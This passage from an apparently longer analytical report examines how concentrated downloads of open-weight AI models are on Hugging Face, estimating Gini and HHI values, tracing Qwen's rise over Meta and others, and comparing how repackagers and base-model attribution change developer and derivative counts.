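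People also download models from other sites, such as ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models. Alibaba puts Qwen's downloads across all platforms at more than 3 billion, while Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion on the Hub in 2026, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give Qwen's downloads from other sites, because Alibaba's figure is a running total and Hugging Face's covers part of one year. The downloads missing from the Hub's records are unlikely to be spread evenly. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* notes that the Hub is not accessible in China, so its records probably miss much of the domestic use of Chinese models.

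The data omit some downloads from the Hub because Longpre and colleagues include only models that were public when they collected their records. This leaves out models that their owners had deleted, renamed or made private. Runway's original repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is probably among them, with almost two years of downloads from the period when image generators were spreading activity across the Hub. Leaving out one of the most popular models of those years probably makes use look more widely spread than it was.

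## Has use become concentrated on fewer models?

Downloads of open-weight models are extremely unequal, and already were several years ago. There is less evidence on whether they are becoming more unequal. Even if most models continue to have almost no users, the few at the top could gain share, lose it or change places.

### How unequal downloads are

On the Hugging Face Hub, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. This figure comes from The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news digest's summary of Hugging Face's review of the Hub for the first seven months of 2026.

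The Hub had 2.96 million models at the time, so 1.5% is about 44,000 models. The figure doesn't show how downloads are divided among those 44,000. The HHI would be about 0.00002 if they all had equal shares, and close to 1 if one of them had nearly all the downloads. The Gini coefficient must be at least 0.992 − 0.015 = 0.977, which is its value when downloads are spread equally within the top group and equally among the remaining models.

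Downloads were already this skewed when the Hub hosted about 350,000 models. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) found that 1% of models had 99% of downloads. That 1% was about 3,500 models, so the number of models that account for nearly all downloads seems to have grown more than tenfold. The comparison is rough because the result depends on the period each count covers.

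The 2026 review reports that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. A year earlier, *Economies of Open Intelligence* excluded only about 55% of models using the same threshold. The difference probably doesn't reflect a trend. The two figures imply that the number of models above the threshold fell from 851,000 in August 2025 to about 426,000 in August 2026. Lifetime downloads should never fall, and it is hard to believe that developers deleted half of the Hub's better-used models, so the two counts must differ in some way that neither source explains.

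Friedman's snapshot of July 2026 covers the 3,000 most downloaded models. The top model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 9.1% of their downloads over 30 days, while the top ten had 24.8%, the top 100 had 53.4% and the top 1,000 had 89.2%. Friedman calculates a Gini coefficient of about 0.78, well below 0.977, mainly because the sample leaves out millions of models that hardly anyone downloads. The download shares imply an HHI between about 0.012 and 0.024, equivalent to 40 to 80 models splitting the downloads equally.

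The HHI is lower still in data from Longpre and colleagues, who exclude same-day repeat downloads and models over a year old. In the year to August 2025, the most popular new model, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8% of downloads, and the top ten together had 13.2%. The model HHI for that year was between about 0.002 and 0.009, equivalent to roughly 110 to 460 equally popular models.

Use can be very unequal without any single model dominating. The Gini coefficient is close to 1 because a huge number of models have almost no users, and the HHI is close to 0 because people still use a great many others.

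The top-ten share of 13.2% is not comparable with Friedman's 24.8%, so the two figures don't show that the share nearly doubled in a year. The first ranking excludes old models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, while the second includes them and counts every repeat request.

### A share that belongs to 2,875 models, not 200

In its spring 2026 review, Hugging Face wrote that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads. It gave no source, but a paper by Longpre and colleagues reports the same percentage for a different group of models. The review's four authors all worked on that paper, so the number almost certainly comes from there.

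In the paper, the 49.6% belongs to the 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks. That is about 0.15% of the models then on the Hub, and fourteen times as many models as in Hugging Face's version.

The top 200 models over the whole five years must have had less than 49.6% of downloads, and probably had much less. In any given week, no set of 200 models can have more downloads than that week's top 200, so the five-year top 200 can't have more downloads than the weekly leaders had in the weeks when they led. The 49.6% also includes the leaders' downloads from all the other weeks.

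Downloads are still unevenly spread after this correction. In Friedman's raw counts, 100 models accounted for 53.4% of downloads in the sample. But those counts cover a single month, which leaves little time for change in which models lead.

Over 265 weeks, 2,875 models appeared in the weekly top 200. With no turnover, there would have been only 200. The average model spent about 18 weeks on the list, and after the first week, about ten models a week entered it for the first time. The 18-week average could also reflect a stable core of old models with much faster turnover around it, as the evidence on new releases suggests.

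### Why new models fade and old ones stay

Interest in an open-weight model tends to peak almost immediately after release. Hugging Face's spring review puts the average length of engagement at about six weeks, citing *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* by Choksi and colleagues. The review doesn't define engagement, so the figure may reflect attention more than use. According to the review, developers who stop releasing updates tend to lose share quickly, and DeepSeek stayed competitive by following V3 with R1 and then V3.2.

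The models that attract the most attention on the Hub, measured by users' likes, are mostly not the most downloaded. Only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded in Hugging Face's summer figures, The AI Wire reports. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026 but had only 5,156 likes, or one for every 300,000 of those downloads. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the site, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

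None of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2026, while thirteen were listed as dating from 2022. Some of the thirteen are probably older, because the Hub did not record creation dates before 2022. TheCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* notes that the ranking counts only downloads made during 2026, so downloads from earlier years did not put the older models ahead. However, those models were available for the full seven months, while a model released in June had only a few weeks.

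These models lead partly because most are small, and small models run on almost any hardware. Among models with a stated size, those with fewer than a billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads, according to theCUBE Research, and those with more than 100 billion have about 1%. Automated requests also add to the leading models' download counts.

Embedding models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 are also unusually hard to replace. A search tool can't compare the lists of numbers produced by two different models, so a company that switches has to process its whole archive again. A developer who uses a chat model can often switch by changing a name in the settings and checking that the new model's answers are good enough. This helps explain why chat models are replaced often while the models behind search tools stay in use for years.

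### The fall after 2022 and the rise in 2025

Longpre and colleagues find that concentration among individual models fell from late 2022, most steeply in early 2024, and rose again in 2025. They chart the HHI, the Gini coefficient and the shares of the top model, the top ten and so on, but they don't tabulate the values, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size.

One reason for the fall is that the Hub stopped being mainly a place for text classifiers and embedding models, a change visible in the annotated sample of 2,875 models.

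| Share of downloads in the sample | To end of 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding and classification | 75.2% | 28.5% | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Text generation | 21.0% | 11.0% | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| Image generation | 0.3% | 27.9% | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| Image embedding | 0.2% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 6.6% |
| Audio | 1.0% | 7.4% | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| HHI across all ten categories | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

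The last row comes from squaring the shares of all ten categories that Longpre and colleagues use, including five small ones not shown. Concentration among kinds of model dropped by two-thirds in 2023 and has edged down since. Concentration among individual models therefore rose again in 2025 without one kind becoming dominant again. Longpre and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing shares of individual Chinese models. That fits the recovery of text generation, the category that includes DeepSeek-R1.

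Part of the earlier fall may be an artefact of missing dates. BERT was on the Hub in 2019 and the download records begin in June 2020, so the one-year window should exclude almost all of its downloads. Yet the standard version of BERT shares first place in the team's five-year ranking, with 2.9%. The most likely explanation is that the data give BERT and its contemporaries a 2022 release date, because the Hub has no creation dates from before that year.

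If so, several of the most popular models dropped out of the count together in 2023, which would probably have lowered measured concentration even if nobody had changed what they downloaded. This can't fully explain the fall for developers and countries, because that fall also appears with no age limit, but there is no such check for single models.

The rise in 2025 started from a low level, and the model HHI for the year to August was still no more than 0.009, though it may have been higher in some weeks. If a different new model took 24% of downloads each month and then disappeared, the HHI in any one month would be at least 0.24² = 0.058. Over the year, however, each of the twelve models would have only 2% of downloads, and together they would add just 12 × 0.02² = 0.005. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so its share was probably much larger for a few weeks than its 2.8% for the year.

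The published figures don't show whether the 2025 rise in concentration came from a series of short-lived hits or from a single model that kept gaining users, which would be more worrying. The series also ends in August 2025, about eight months into the rise. Friedman's snapshot and Hugging Face's 2026 figures can't extend it because they use raw counts and include old models.

### Faults and dependence

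Concentration among models matters most when a widely used model has a flaw. If all-MiniLM-L6-v2 handled a particular language badly, search tools from unrelated companies would tend to miss the same documents. Its developers could publish a better version but couldn't change the copies people had already saved.

The best guide to this risk is the affected model's share of downloads. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 made up 9.1% of downloads in Friedman's sample, although repeat requests make it impossible to convert this into a number of products. The HHI is more useful for estimating how often two users would share the same fault, whichever model it was in. For new models in the year to August 2025, the chance that two random downloads were of the same model was below 1%.

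Both figures understate the exposure, because a copy or derivative usually inherits the original's faults. The model HHI counts the two re-uploaded copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the same year's ranking as separate models, but a fault in the original weights would affect both.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also a model that people kept depending on after its publisher stopped supporting it. Runway deleted the original repository, so any program that downloaded the files from there had to get them elsewhere. The popularity of the re-uploaded copies suggests that many users stayed with the model. Because the weights were already public, other people could replace the missing files, which would have been impossible with a closed model. Correcting a fault in the training would have been harder, since it takes far more computing power and expertise than uploading a copy.

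These figures don't measure competition among firms, because one firm can publish several popular models. DeepSeek published three of the ten most popular new models in the year to August 2025, and its account had 9.6% of all downloads. That share alone adds 0.0092 (its square) to the developer HHI, which is about as high as the entire model HHI could be. Turnover among models may also leave a firm's position unchanged. For example, DeepSeek keeps its users when they move from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, even though the ranking of models changes.

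## Do fewer developers account for more of the downloads?

Across all kinds of model on the Hub, many more developers shared the downloads in 2025 than in 2021, although concentration had begun to rise again. Among language models alone, Alibaba's Qwen has moved far ahead of every other developer, with about half of downloads by September 2026.

### Three periods on the Hub

*Economies of Open Intelligence* divides the Hub's history into three periods. In the first, which ended in late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and the hundred largest developers had more than 90%. Most of the popular models were small models for classifying or indexing text.

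The developer HHI began this period at about 0.3, the value that three or four equal developers would produce. Downloads were probably less evenly split than that. Even if the three firms had 60% of downloads between them, one of them would need more than half of all downloads for the index to reach 0.3. That firm was probably Google, whose BERT was the standard text model of the time, but Longpre and colleagues don't give each firm's share.

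The second period began with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. Anyone with a good graphics card could adapt it to a particular artistic style by training a small adapter or using textual inversion, which leaves the model unchanged and stores the style as an extra keyword. Thousands of people uploaded their results. Models built on the same design as Stable Diffusion rose from under 1% of downloads to 20% in about a year, and the share of downloads from developers outside the twenty largest rose from about 20% to more than 50%.

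The list of twenty developers seems to be fixed for the whole five years, so a developer that was popular only briefly could be counted among the rest. The HHI, which doesn't depend on such a list, also fell, most steeply in early 2024. Some large firms lost ground, but OpenAI's models became more popular in these years, mainly CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

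Google ranks first over the five years, with only 6.5% of downloads. Two personal accounts known for add-ons to image generators, Bingsu (5.3%) and lllyasviel (4.7%), rank ahead of Meta (4.6%) and OpenAI (3.6%). Google could have had half of the downloads in 2021 and still have a five-year share this low, because the Hub had far fewer downloads then than in later years.

The third period began in late 2024. Longpre and colleagues find that concentration rose again in 2025, and they attribute this to Chinese developers. In the year to August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen had 4.6%. The largest share, 16.4%, belonged to lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models. Google, Meta and OpenAI were outside the top ten, where the lowest share was 2.2%.

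The top ten developers accounted for 53.4% of downloads. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration among developers was between 0.046 and 0.057 for the year, less than a fifth of its 2021 level. The comparison is rough because an annual index can hide short-lived leads, but concentration also peaks in the first period in the paper's charts.

The repackager lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads, contributes 0.027 to the HHI, about half of the total, while the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Qwen together contribute 0.011. The shares appear to credit downloads to whoever uploaded the model. If lmstudio-community's downloads were credited to the original developers instead, the HHI would rise if most were copies of DeepSeek's models and fall if they were copies of models from many different firms.

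### Companies, communities and individuals

Companies have lost share to individuals and volunteer groups, according to the 2,875 models that the team's annotators labelled by hand.

| Share of downloads in the annotated sample | To end of 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
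| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

Three-quarters of the companies' decline had happened by 2023, the first full year after Stable Diffusion's release. In 2025, unaffiliated users stopped gaining, and the growth was among what the Hub calls communities, often volunteer teams that run open-source projects.

The unaffiliated users' 39% is a share of downloads in the annotated sample, although Hugging Face's spring review, which repeats these figures, describes it as a share of "all downloads". The nearest figure for all models is 33.8%, which is unaffiliated users' share of downloads of newly created models in the year to August 2025.

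A category's share is also a poor measure of how concentrated downloads are among its members. If one firm had all of the companies' 37%, it would add 0.14 to the developer HHI, while ten firms splitting it equally would together add only 0.014. Thousands of individuals with 39% between them would add almost nothing, unless a few accounts like Bingsu's had most of it.

### Language models have had one leader after another

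Many of the new developers entered the field with image generators, which Lambert and Brand exclude. In their data, one firm has usually been far ahead in downloads.

The first was Mistral, from late 2023. Lambert and Brand write that the leading region in each phase had more than half of all downloads, and that Europe's early lead came only from two Mistral models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Mistral must therefore have had more than half of all downloads, which puts the HHI above 0.25. The data would have shown high concentration in any case, because the records before July 2025 cover only six organisations' models, so the HHI could not be below 0.167.

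Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and by early 2025 it had overtaken every other developer in cumulative downloads. By then Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, was already gaining quickly. Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 4 both came out in April 2025. Qwen's growth sped up after that, while Meta's levelled off. In September 2025, Qwen passed Llama in cumulative downloads, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million of the 2.04 billion total downloads, and Llama had 476.0 million.

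Qwen's 46% share of downloads contributes 0.213 to the developer HHI and Llama's 23% contributes 0.054, for a total of 0.27. The other developers can add little to this. Developers in China had 1.15 billion downloads, those in the United States 723 million and those in Europe 163 million. Even if a single developer had all of the remaining downloads in each region, the HHI would be just under 0.30. The field was therefore about as concentrated as one with three or four developers of equal size, much like the whole Hub in 2021.

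Qwen's share of new downloads was higher still, at between 50% and 55% in the year to March 2026. Total downloads rose by 1.70 billion that year. Qwen started the year with at most 97 million, the figure for all Chinese developers combined, so it gained at least 845 million.

In February 2026, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, while eight other leading developers had 71.2 million combined. Qwen's share among the nine was 68%, and their HHI was at least 0.48. The other eight may not be the next largest by downloads. For a similar comparison in December, Lambert and Brand list Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not Google, whose small Gemma models are popular. If the February comparison also left out Google, Qwen's share of all language-model downloads that month was below 68%.

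### Qwen's lead is mostly in small models

About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Qwen has 44% of those. DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads. Lambert and Brand call this the only size class in which Qwen has no significant lead. But their lists of the ten most-downloaded models in each class, from 23 May 2026, suggest there is at least one other. The shares below come from adding up the downloads of each developer's models in those lists.

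| Parameters | Largest developer | Second-largest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Alibaba (Qwen), 62% | Google, 18% |
| 1–5 billion | Alibaba (Qwen), 81% | Meta, 19% |
| 7–9 billion | Alibaba (Qwen), 45% | Meta, 41% |
| 10–50 billion | Alibaba (Qwen), 40% | OpenAI, 25% |
| 50–100 billion | Meta, 55% | Alibaba (Qwen), 32% |
| 100–250 billion | OpenAI, 48% | Mistral, 27% |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek, 60% | Meta, 21% |

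Four different developers lead at least one size class. Across the 30 listed models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the developer HHI is 0.48, about what it would be if two developers had equal shares. Across the 40 larger models it is 0.19, equivalent to about five equal developers. These lists cover only ten models per class, so they can overstate a developer's share. DeepSeek, for example, has 60% of the downloads in its top ten but 47% in its whole class. Still, someone choosing a model for a server with several graphics cards has more alternatives than the overall figures suggest.

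Qwen's 44% share of downloads for models below 10 billion parameters is hard to reconcile with its 46% share overall. If models in that range account for three-quarters of downloads, Qwen would need about 53% of the downloads of larger models to reach 46%, but its share in the lists is 28%. The shares by size probably come from an earlier or differently filtered count, so they are more reliable for identifying which developer leads each size class than for measuring its lead.

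A few small models account for much of Qwen's total. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, including compressed editions. OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai had 32.8 million combined. Automated tests probably inflate Qwen's figure.

### Summer and autumn 2026

Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, a running total for all platforms. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports this beside 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, but those two figures cover only the Hub in 2026. The resulting ratios, about seven to one over Google and thirteen to one over Meta, therefore compare different platforms and periods.

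Hugging Face's figure for Qwen on the same basis is 2.045 billion, as CCPIT reported. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* ("Qwen overtook Meta's and Google's models in downloads"), on the Russian technology site iXBT, also reported the two totals separately. On the Hub's figures, Qwen had 4.9 times Google's downloads and 9 times Meta's. The headline correctly put Qwen ahead but overstated its lead by almost half.

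Rai also wrote that Qwen had reached the 3 billion downloads in the past six months, whereas CCPIT calls the figure a cumulative total. CCPIT's version is more likely, because 3 billion downloads in six months would require about a billion from platforms other than the Hub, even if all of Qwen's 2026 Hub downloads fell within that period.

The comparison also leaves out some of the Hub's most popular models. The search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had nearly four times Google's total downloads and three-quarters of Qwen's. Google's 418 million may not include BERT, which is on the Hub under a separate account, google-bert. Qwen is the most downloaded family from a major language-model developer, but this comparison doesn't show how it ranks against every account on the Hub.

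Qwen's share of language-model downloads rose from 7% in July 2024 to 29% in September 2025 and 51% in September 2026, according to *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), a later analysis by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The analysis uses a daily archive of the Hub's 30-day download counts. Meta's monthly downloads fell by 19% in the year to September 2026, from 50.7 million to 40.8 million, while the total grew 2.8-fold, so Meta's share fell from about 16% to 4.6%.

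Qwen and Meta's combined contribution to the HHI therefore rose from 0.11 to 0.26 in twelve months, and by the end nearly all of it came from Qwen. Overall concentration among language models must also have risen, unless two other developers had nearly matched Qwen in 2025. The Stochastic Parrot credits each download to the developer of the base model, which favours firms whose models are often copied, so its 51% is not a direct continuation of Lambert and Brand's 46%. The trend within its own series is more informative because the crediting rule stays the same.

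Publishing many models has not been enough to catch up with Qwen. AMD and Nvidia each released more than 200 in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else, according to The AI Wire. Both companies release models partly to demonstrate their chips. In Lambert and Brand's data, Nvidia had only 30.7 million downloads by late March, about 3% of Qwen's total. OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, which has only a handful of models, had about 79 million downloads by spring 2026, and its monthly downloads had passed those of Mistral's entire catalogue.

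### Why the two answers differ

Qwen's share of downloads is 46% in Lambert and Brand's data but 4.6% in the latest ranking by Longpre and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from which models are counted. The ranking covers all types of model, and text generators had only about 20% of downloads in the annotated sample in 2025. If that also held for the whole Hub, and if nearly all of Qwen's downloads were for text generation, its 4.6% of all downloads would be about 23% of text-generation downloads.

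A count from June 2026 suggests a similar effect. Among the 1,000 most downloaded models of all kinds, Qwen had 18.5% of downloads and the top five organisations had 46%, according to MoClaw's *Hugging Face Hub State 2026* (2026). These figures imply a developer HHI between 0.05 and 0.09, but they need some caution because MoClaw is a software vendor and its article is not always consistent. Even with Qwen in the lead and repeat requests included, the Hub as a whole looked far less concentrated than language models alone.

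DeepSeek has twice Qwen's share in the ranking by Longpre and colleagues, but Qwen is far ahead in Lambert and Brand's data. Differences in which models the studies count can't explain this, because both developers mainly make language models. Leaving out image generators would raise both of their shares but hardly change the ratio between them.

The difference in end dates doesn't explain the disagreement either. In Lambert and Brand's record, Qwen had 325 million downloads by the end of August 2025, when the other study's data end. DeepSeek had at most 128 million by then, since it only reached that total in January 2026. Qwen therefore had at least 2.5 times as many downloads as DeepSeek in Lambert and Brand's record, but less than half as many in the other study.

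The remaining explanation is a difference in counting rules. Lambert and Brand include Qwen models released before August 2024, which the one-year ranking excludes. These models may not explain much of the difference, since Qwen was still a minor family then. Repeat requests are a more likely cause. Qwen's most popular models are small enough for routine automated testing, while DeepSeek's best-known ones are far too large, so deduplication should remove a larger share of Qwen's total than of DeepSeek's.

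The 2026 figures also include repeat requests, so they may misstate the size of Qwen's lead. The existence of the lead is less doubtful, because Qwen's total on the Hub was nine times Meta's, and Meta also publishes small models that automated tests use.

The period covered still affects the gap, though it can't explain the disagreement over DeepSeek. Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, and about two-thirds of them came after August 2025, too late for Longpre and colleagues to include.

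The 4.6% share is also for a single year, whereas the 46% share is a running total. Comparing single-year shares would widen the gap, since Qwen had between 50% and 55% of new downloads in the year to March 2026. Running totals are slow to show a change of leader because they include old downloads. Meta's 23% in March 2026 still included all the downloads from when Llama was the usual choice. Monthly counts show such changes at once, but they also jump with each release. Qwen had 1.4 times the downloads of its eight rivals in December 2025 and 2.2 times in February 2026, the month Qwen3.5 came out.

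## Who is credited when a model is adapted or repackaged?

*Economies of Open Intelligence* lists the ten most downloaded new models for the year to August 2025. Judging by their names, seven were copies or conversions of other people's work. These included compressed versions of a Llama model and a Qwen model, and the video generator Wan 2.1 repackaged for a program called ComfyUI. The other three came directly from DeepSeek, which trained them. A developer's share of downloads therefore depends heavily on who is credited for copies and conversions.

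### One download under two rules

LM Studio is a desktop program for running language models. An account called lmstudio-community publishes compressed copies of popular models for it. Suppose someone downloads the account's GGUF edition of Qwen3-8B, a text model with 8 billion parameters.

| | Uploader attribution | Base-model attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | lmstudio-community | Qwen |
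| Type of organisation | Community | Company |
| Country | International/Online | China |

Longpre and colleagues class lmstudio-community as an international or online organisation, and its category is probably "community". Qwen's *Collections* page on the Hub labels it a "company". When someone downloads a Qwen model repackaged by lmstudio-community, crediting the uploader makes the Hub look less dependent on companies and on China, while crediting the base model's developer makes it look more dependent on both.

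The preprint of *Economies of Open Intelligence* contains both rules but no procedure for applying the second. Longpre and colleagues added one in the revised version. They follow the listed parents back to a root, a model with no known parent. In the example, the path runs from the GGUF file to Qwen3-8B, then to Qwen3-8B-Base, an earlier version that Qwen had not yet trained to follow instructions. About 7% of downloads in the team's annotated sample went to models at least two adaptations away from their root.

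If a model lists several parents, as a merged model does, the team trace its origin through the first one listed. The order may be arbitrary, but this matters little because merged models had only 1.3% of the sample's downloads in 2025, and developers usually merge models with the same architecture, which tend to share a root.

If a model lists no parent, or its parent is no longer public, its downloads stay credited to the uploader. This probably has a larger effect, because anyone who uploads a copy and leaves the parent field blank is credited as its developer. Add-ons that list Runway's deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 as their parent may also now count as original work by whoever uploaded them. These gaps make base-model attribution understate how much people rely on a few developers.

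Complete records can have the opposite drawback of giving adapters no credit for substantial work. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, so that it learned to reason through problems step by step. By May 2026 it had 24.7 million downloads in Lambert and Brand's lists, almost as many as R1 itself. If the records list Qwen's model as the parent, base-model attribution credits all of these downloads to Qwen. A similar model built on Llama had 4.6 million downloads, which would be credited to the United States instead of China even though people chose the model for the training DeepSeek added.

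Uploader attribution can make development look either more or less concentrated. If a hundred people fine-tune the same model and get equal numbers of downloads, the developer HHI is 0.01 under uploader attribution and 1 under base-model attribution. If one repackager converts the models of a hundred different developers, and people download each conversion equally often and never download the originals, the HHI is 1 under uploader attribution and 0.01 under base-model attribution.

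### Which rule the published figures use

*Economies of Open Intelligence* states a rule only in the caption to its charts of developers' and countries' shares over time, where adapted and repackaged models are credited to the developer of the base model. Its rankings must credit the uploader instead, since the top developer for the latest year is lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models. The paper doesn't state which rule applies to its charts of concentration or its breakdown by type of organisation.

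Germany's position suggests how much the rule can matter. Germany has 0.4% of downloads in the ranking for the latest year, but the team describe it as a prominent contributor in the charts. Researchers in Munich helped to create Stable Diffusion, and a German company makes FLUX, another popular image generator. Base-model attribution probably credits Germany with many adaptations of these models that people elsewhere uploaded.

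Even in the charts, the team seems to apply base-model attribution only in part. The legend lists lmstudio-community among the leading developers, although the account should lose nearly all its downloads under this rule. This is probably because the team's family tree covers only the annotated sample. None of lmstudio-community's files is among the ten most popular new models, so each had at most 0.8% of downloads, and it would take more than twenty of them to reach the account's total of 16.4%. Many of these files probably never entered a weekly top 200, so the team would have had no parent model on record for them and left the credit with lmstudio-community.

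Some of the growth these charts show among developers outside the twenty largest may also come from derivatives whose parent models are missing from the tree.

### What repackagers do and what they decide

Three repackagers accounted for almost a quarter of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025: lmstudio-community (16.4%), comfy (5.4%) and mlx-community (2.6%). The comfy account supplies files for ComfyUI, which lets people assemble image and video generators from separate components. The account's edition of Wan 2.1 had 1.2% of downloads. When downloads are credited to the uploader, Alibaba, which trained the model, gets none of these. The mlx-community account converts models for MLX, Apple's software for running them on Mac processors.

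Demand for this work has grown as models have become larger. The average downloaded model in the annotated sample had 827 million parameters in 2023 and 20.8 billion in 2025, although the median was still only 406 million. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of the sample's downloads to 12.2% over the same period. Original developers leave most of the conversion to others. The AI Wire reports that Qwen had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models on the Hub in summer 2026.

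Longpre and colleagues compare repackagers to cloud providers. Hugging Face's spring review finds that repackagers steer "a meaningful portion of what typical users can run". They choose which models to convert, how soon after release, and how much to compress them. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3-8B takes up a little over 4 gigabytes and fits on many laptops. At 8 bits it takes up about twice as much space but loses less accuracy. Beginners will often take whichever file their program suggests, so a repackager whose files are suggested has some influence over which models people try.

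Repackagers have less control over users than cloud providers do. A cloud provider owns scarce hardware and can cut off a customer, while a repackager can't disable a file that someone has already saved. Other people can also quickly replace a bad copy, because converting a model takes free software and doesn't require training the model further. The number of Qwen conversions suggests that many people can do this.

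Some repackagers also supply the copies that others fine-tune. In its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face ranks Unsloth third among sources of derivatives, after Qwen with 151,448 derivatives and Google with 82,506. Hugging Face also reports that Qwen has 2.6 times as many as Meta, the developer of Llama, which gives Meta about 58,000. Unsloth should therefore have more than Meta, between about 58,000 and 82,506.

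Unsloth also makes software for fine-tuning, and people who use it often start from Unsloth's copies of other developers' models. Their fine-tuned models may list Unsloth as the parent even though Qwen or Meta trained the original parameters. An analyst will credit Unsloth unless they trace the model past its immediate parent to the root.

### Which models people build on

Studies of which models descend from which rely largely on what uploaders declare. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg's *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses model pages and other metadata to trace family trees across 1.86 million models on the Hub. The trees vary widely in size and shape, so an average would be a poor guide to how much a typical base model's descendants depend on it.

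Lambert and Brand calculate each developer's share of each month's new derivatives. They count a model if its uploader lists one of their tracked language models as the parent and it has more than five lifetime downloads. They exclude GGUF and MLX conversions. Mistral's share peaked at 57% in December 2023 and Meta's at 44% in August 2024. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, by which time Meta's had fallen to 11%.

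New derivatives were more concentrated in February 2026 than at Meta's peak in August 2024. Qwen and Meta alone contributed 0.69² + 0.11² = 0.49 to the HHI in February 2026. In August 2024, the HHI was at most 0.44, the share of the largest developer. The comparison with Mistral's peak is less clear, because the HHI could have been anywhere from 0.32 to 0.51 then.

Qwen's lasting lead among derivatives began later than June 2024, the date Lambert and Brand give. They attribute that month's outlier mostly to spam that got through their filter, and Meta led in the second half of 2024. From May 2025 to March 2026, Qwen's share was consistently about 40% or more.

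Chinese developers had 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, but all of them except Qwen had only about 1% between them. This group includes DeepSeek, whose best-known models are too large for most people to fine-tune. Derivative shares can therefore miss developers whose models people use without adapting them. They also give every upload equal weight, so a fine-tuned model with six downloads counts as much as one with six million.

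### Why counts of Qwen derivatives differ

Published totals for Qwen range from 113,000 derivatives to more than 300,000.

| Published | Qwen derivatives | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Over 113,000 | Derivatives on the Hub | Hugging Face |
| March 2026 | Over 200,000 | All models on the Hub that tag Qwen | Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Derivatives on the Hub | Constellation Research |
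| August 2026 | Over 300,000 | Alibaba's total for the Qwen ecosystem | Fortune |
| December 2026 | Over 170,000 | Derivatives, from the autumn Hub report | 凤凰网 |

Hugging Face's counts of Qwen derivatives (113,000, 151,448 and 170,000) fit a single series. In its summer report, Hugging Face reported 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. At that rate, growing from 113,000 to 151,448 would take six to seven months, so the March figure of 113,000 probably dates from around January. Another four months of growth would bring the total to about 175,000 by the end of November, in line with the autumn report.

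The 200,000 figure is higher because it includes every model tagged Qwen. An uploader can add a tag without listing a parent model, so the count may include undeclared derivatives as well as models with a looser connection to Qwen.

Alibaba's figure of 300,000 is harder to explain. CCPIT contrasts it with 151,448 "on Hugging Face alone", which implies that the rest are on other platforms. But a looser definition that counts every model tagged with Qwen could account for most of the difference. If the number of tagged models grew in proportion to the number of derivatives, it would have reached about 270,000 by August. The 151,448 figure is better for comparing Qwen with Google or Meta because Hugging Face counted all three on one platform.

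Even this figure doesn't measure what share of development builds on Qwen. The Hub grew from 2.43 million models to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or by about 2,500 a day. Qwen derivatives made up roughly 8% of that growth, compared with 69% of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's data for February. Much of the difference arises because the Hub's total also includes image generators, speech models and many uploads with no declared parent. Qwen can therefore be the usual starting point for people adapting a language model and still account for a small share of the Hub's growth.

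### Does a growing crowd make development decentralised?

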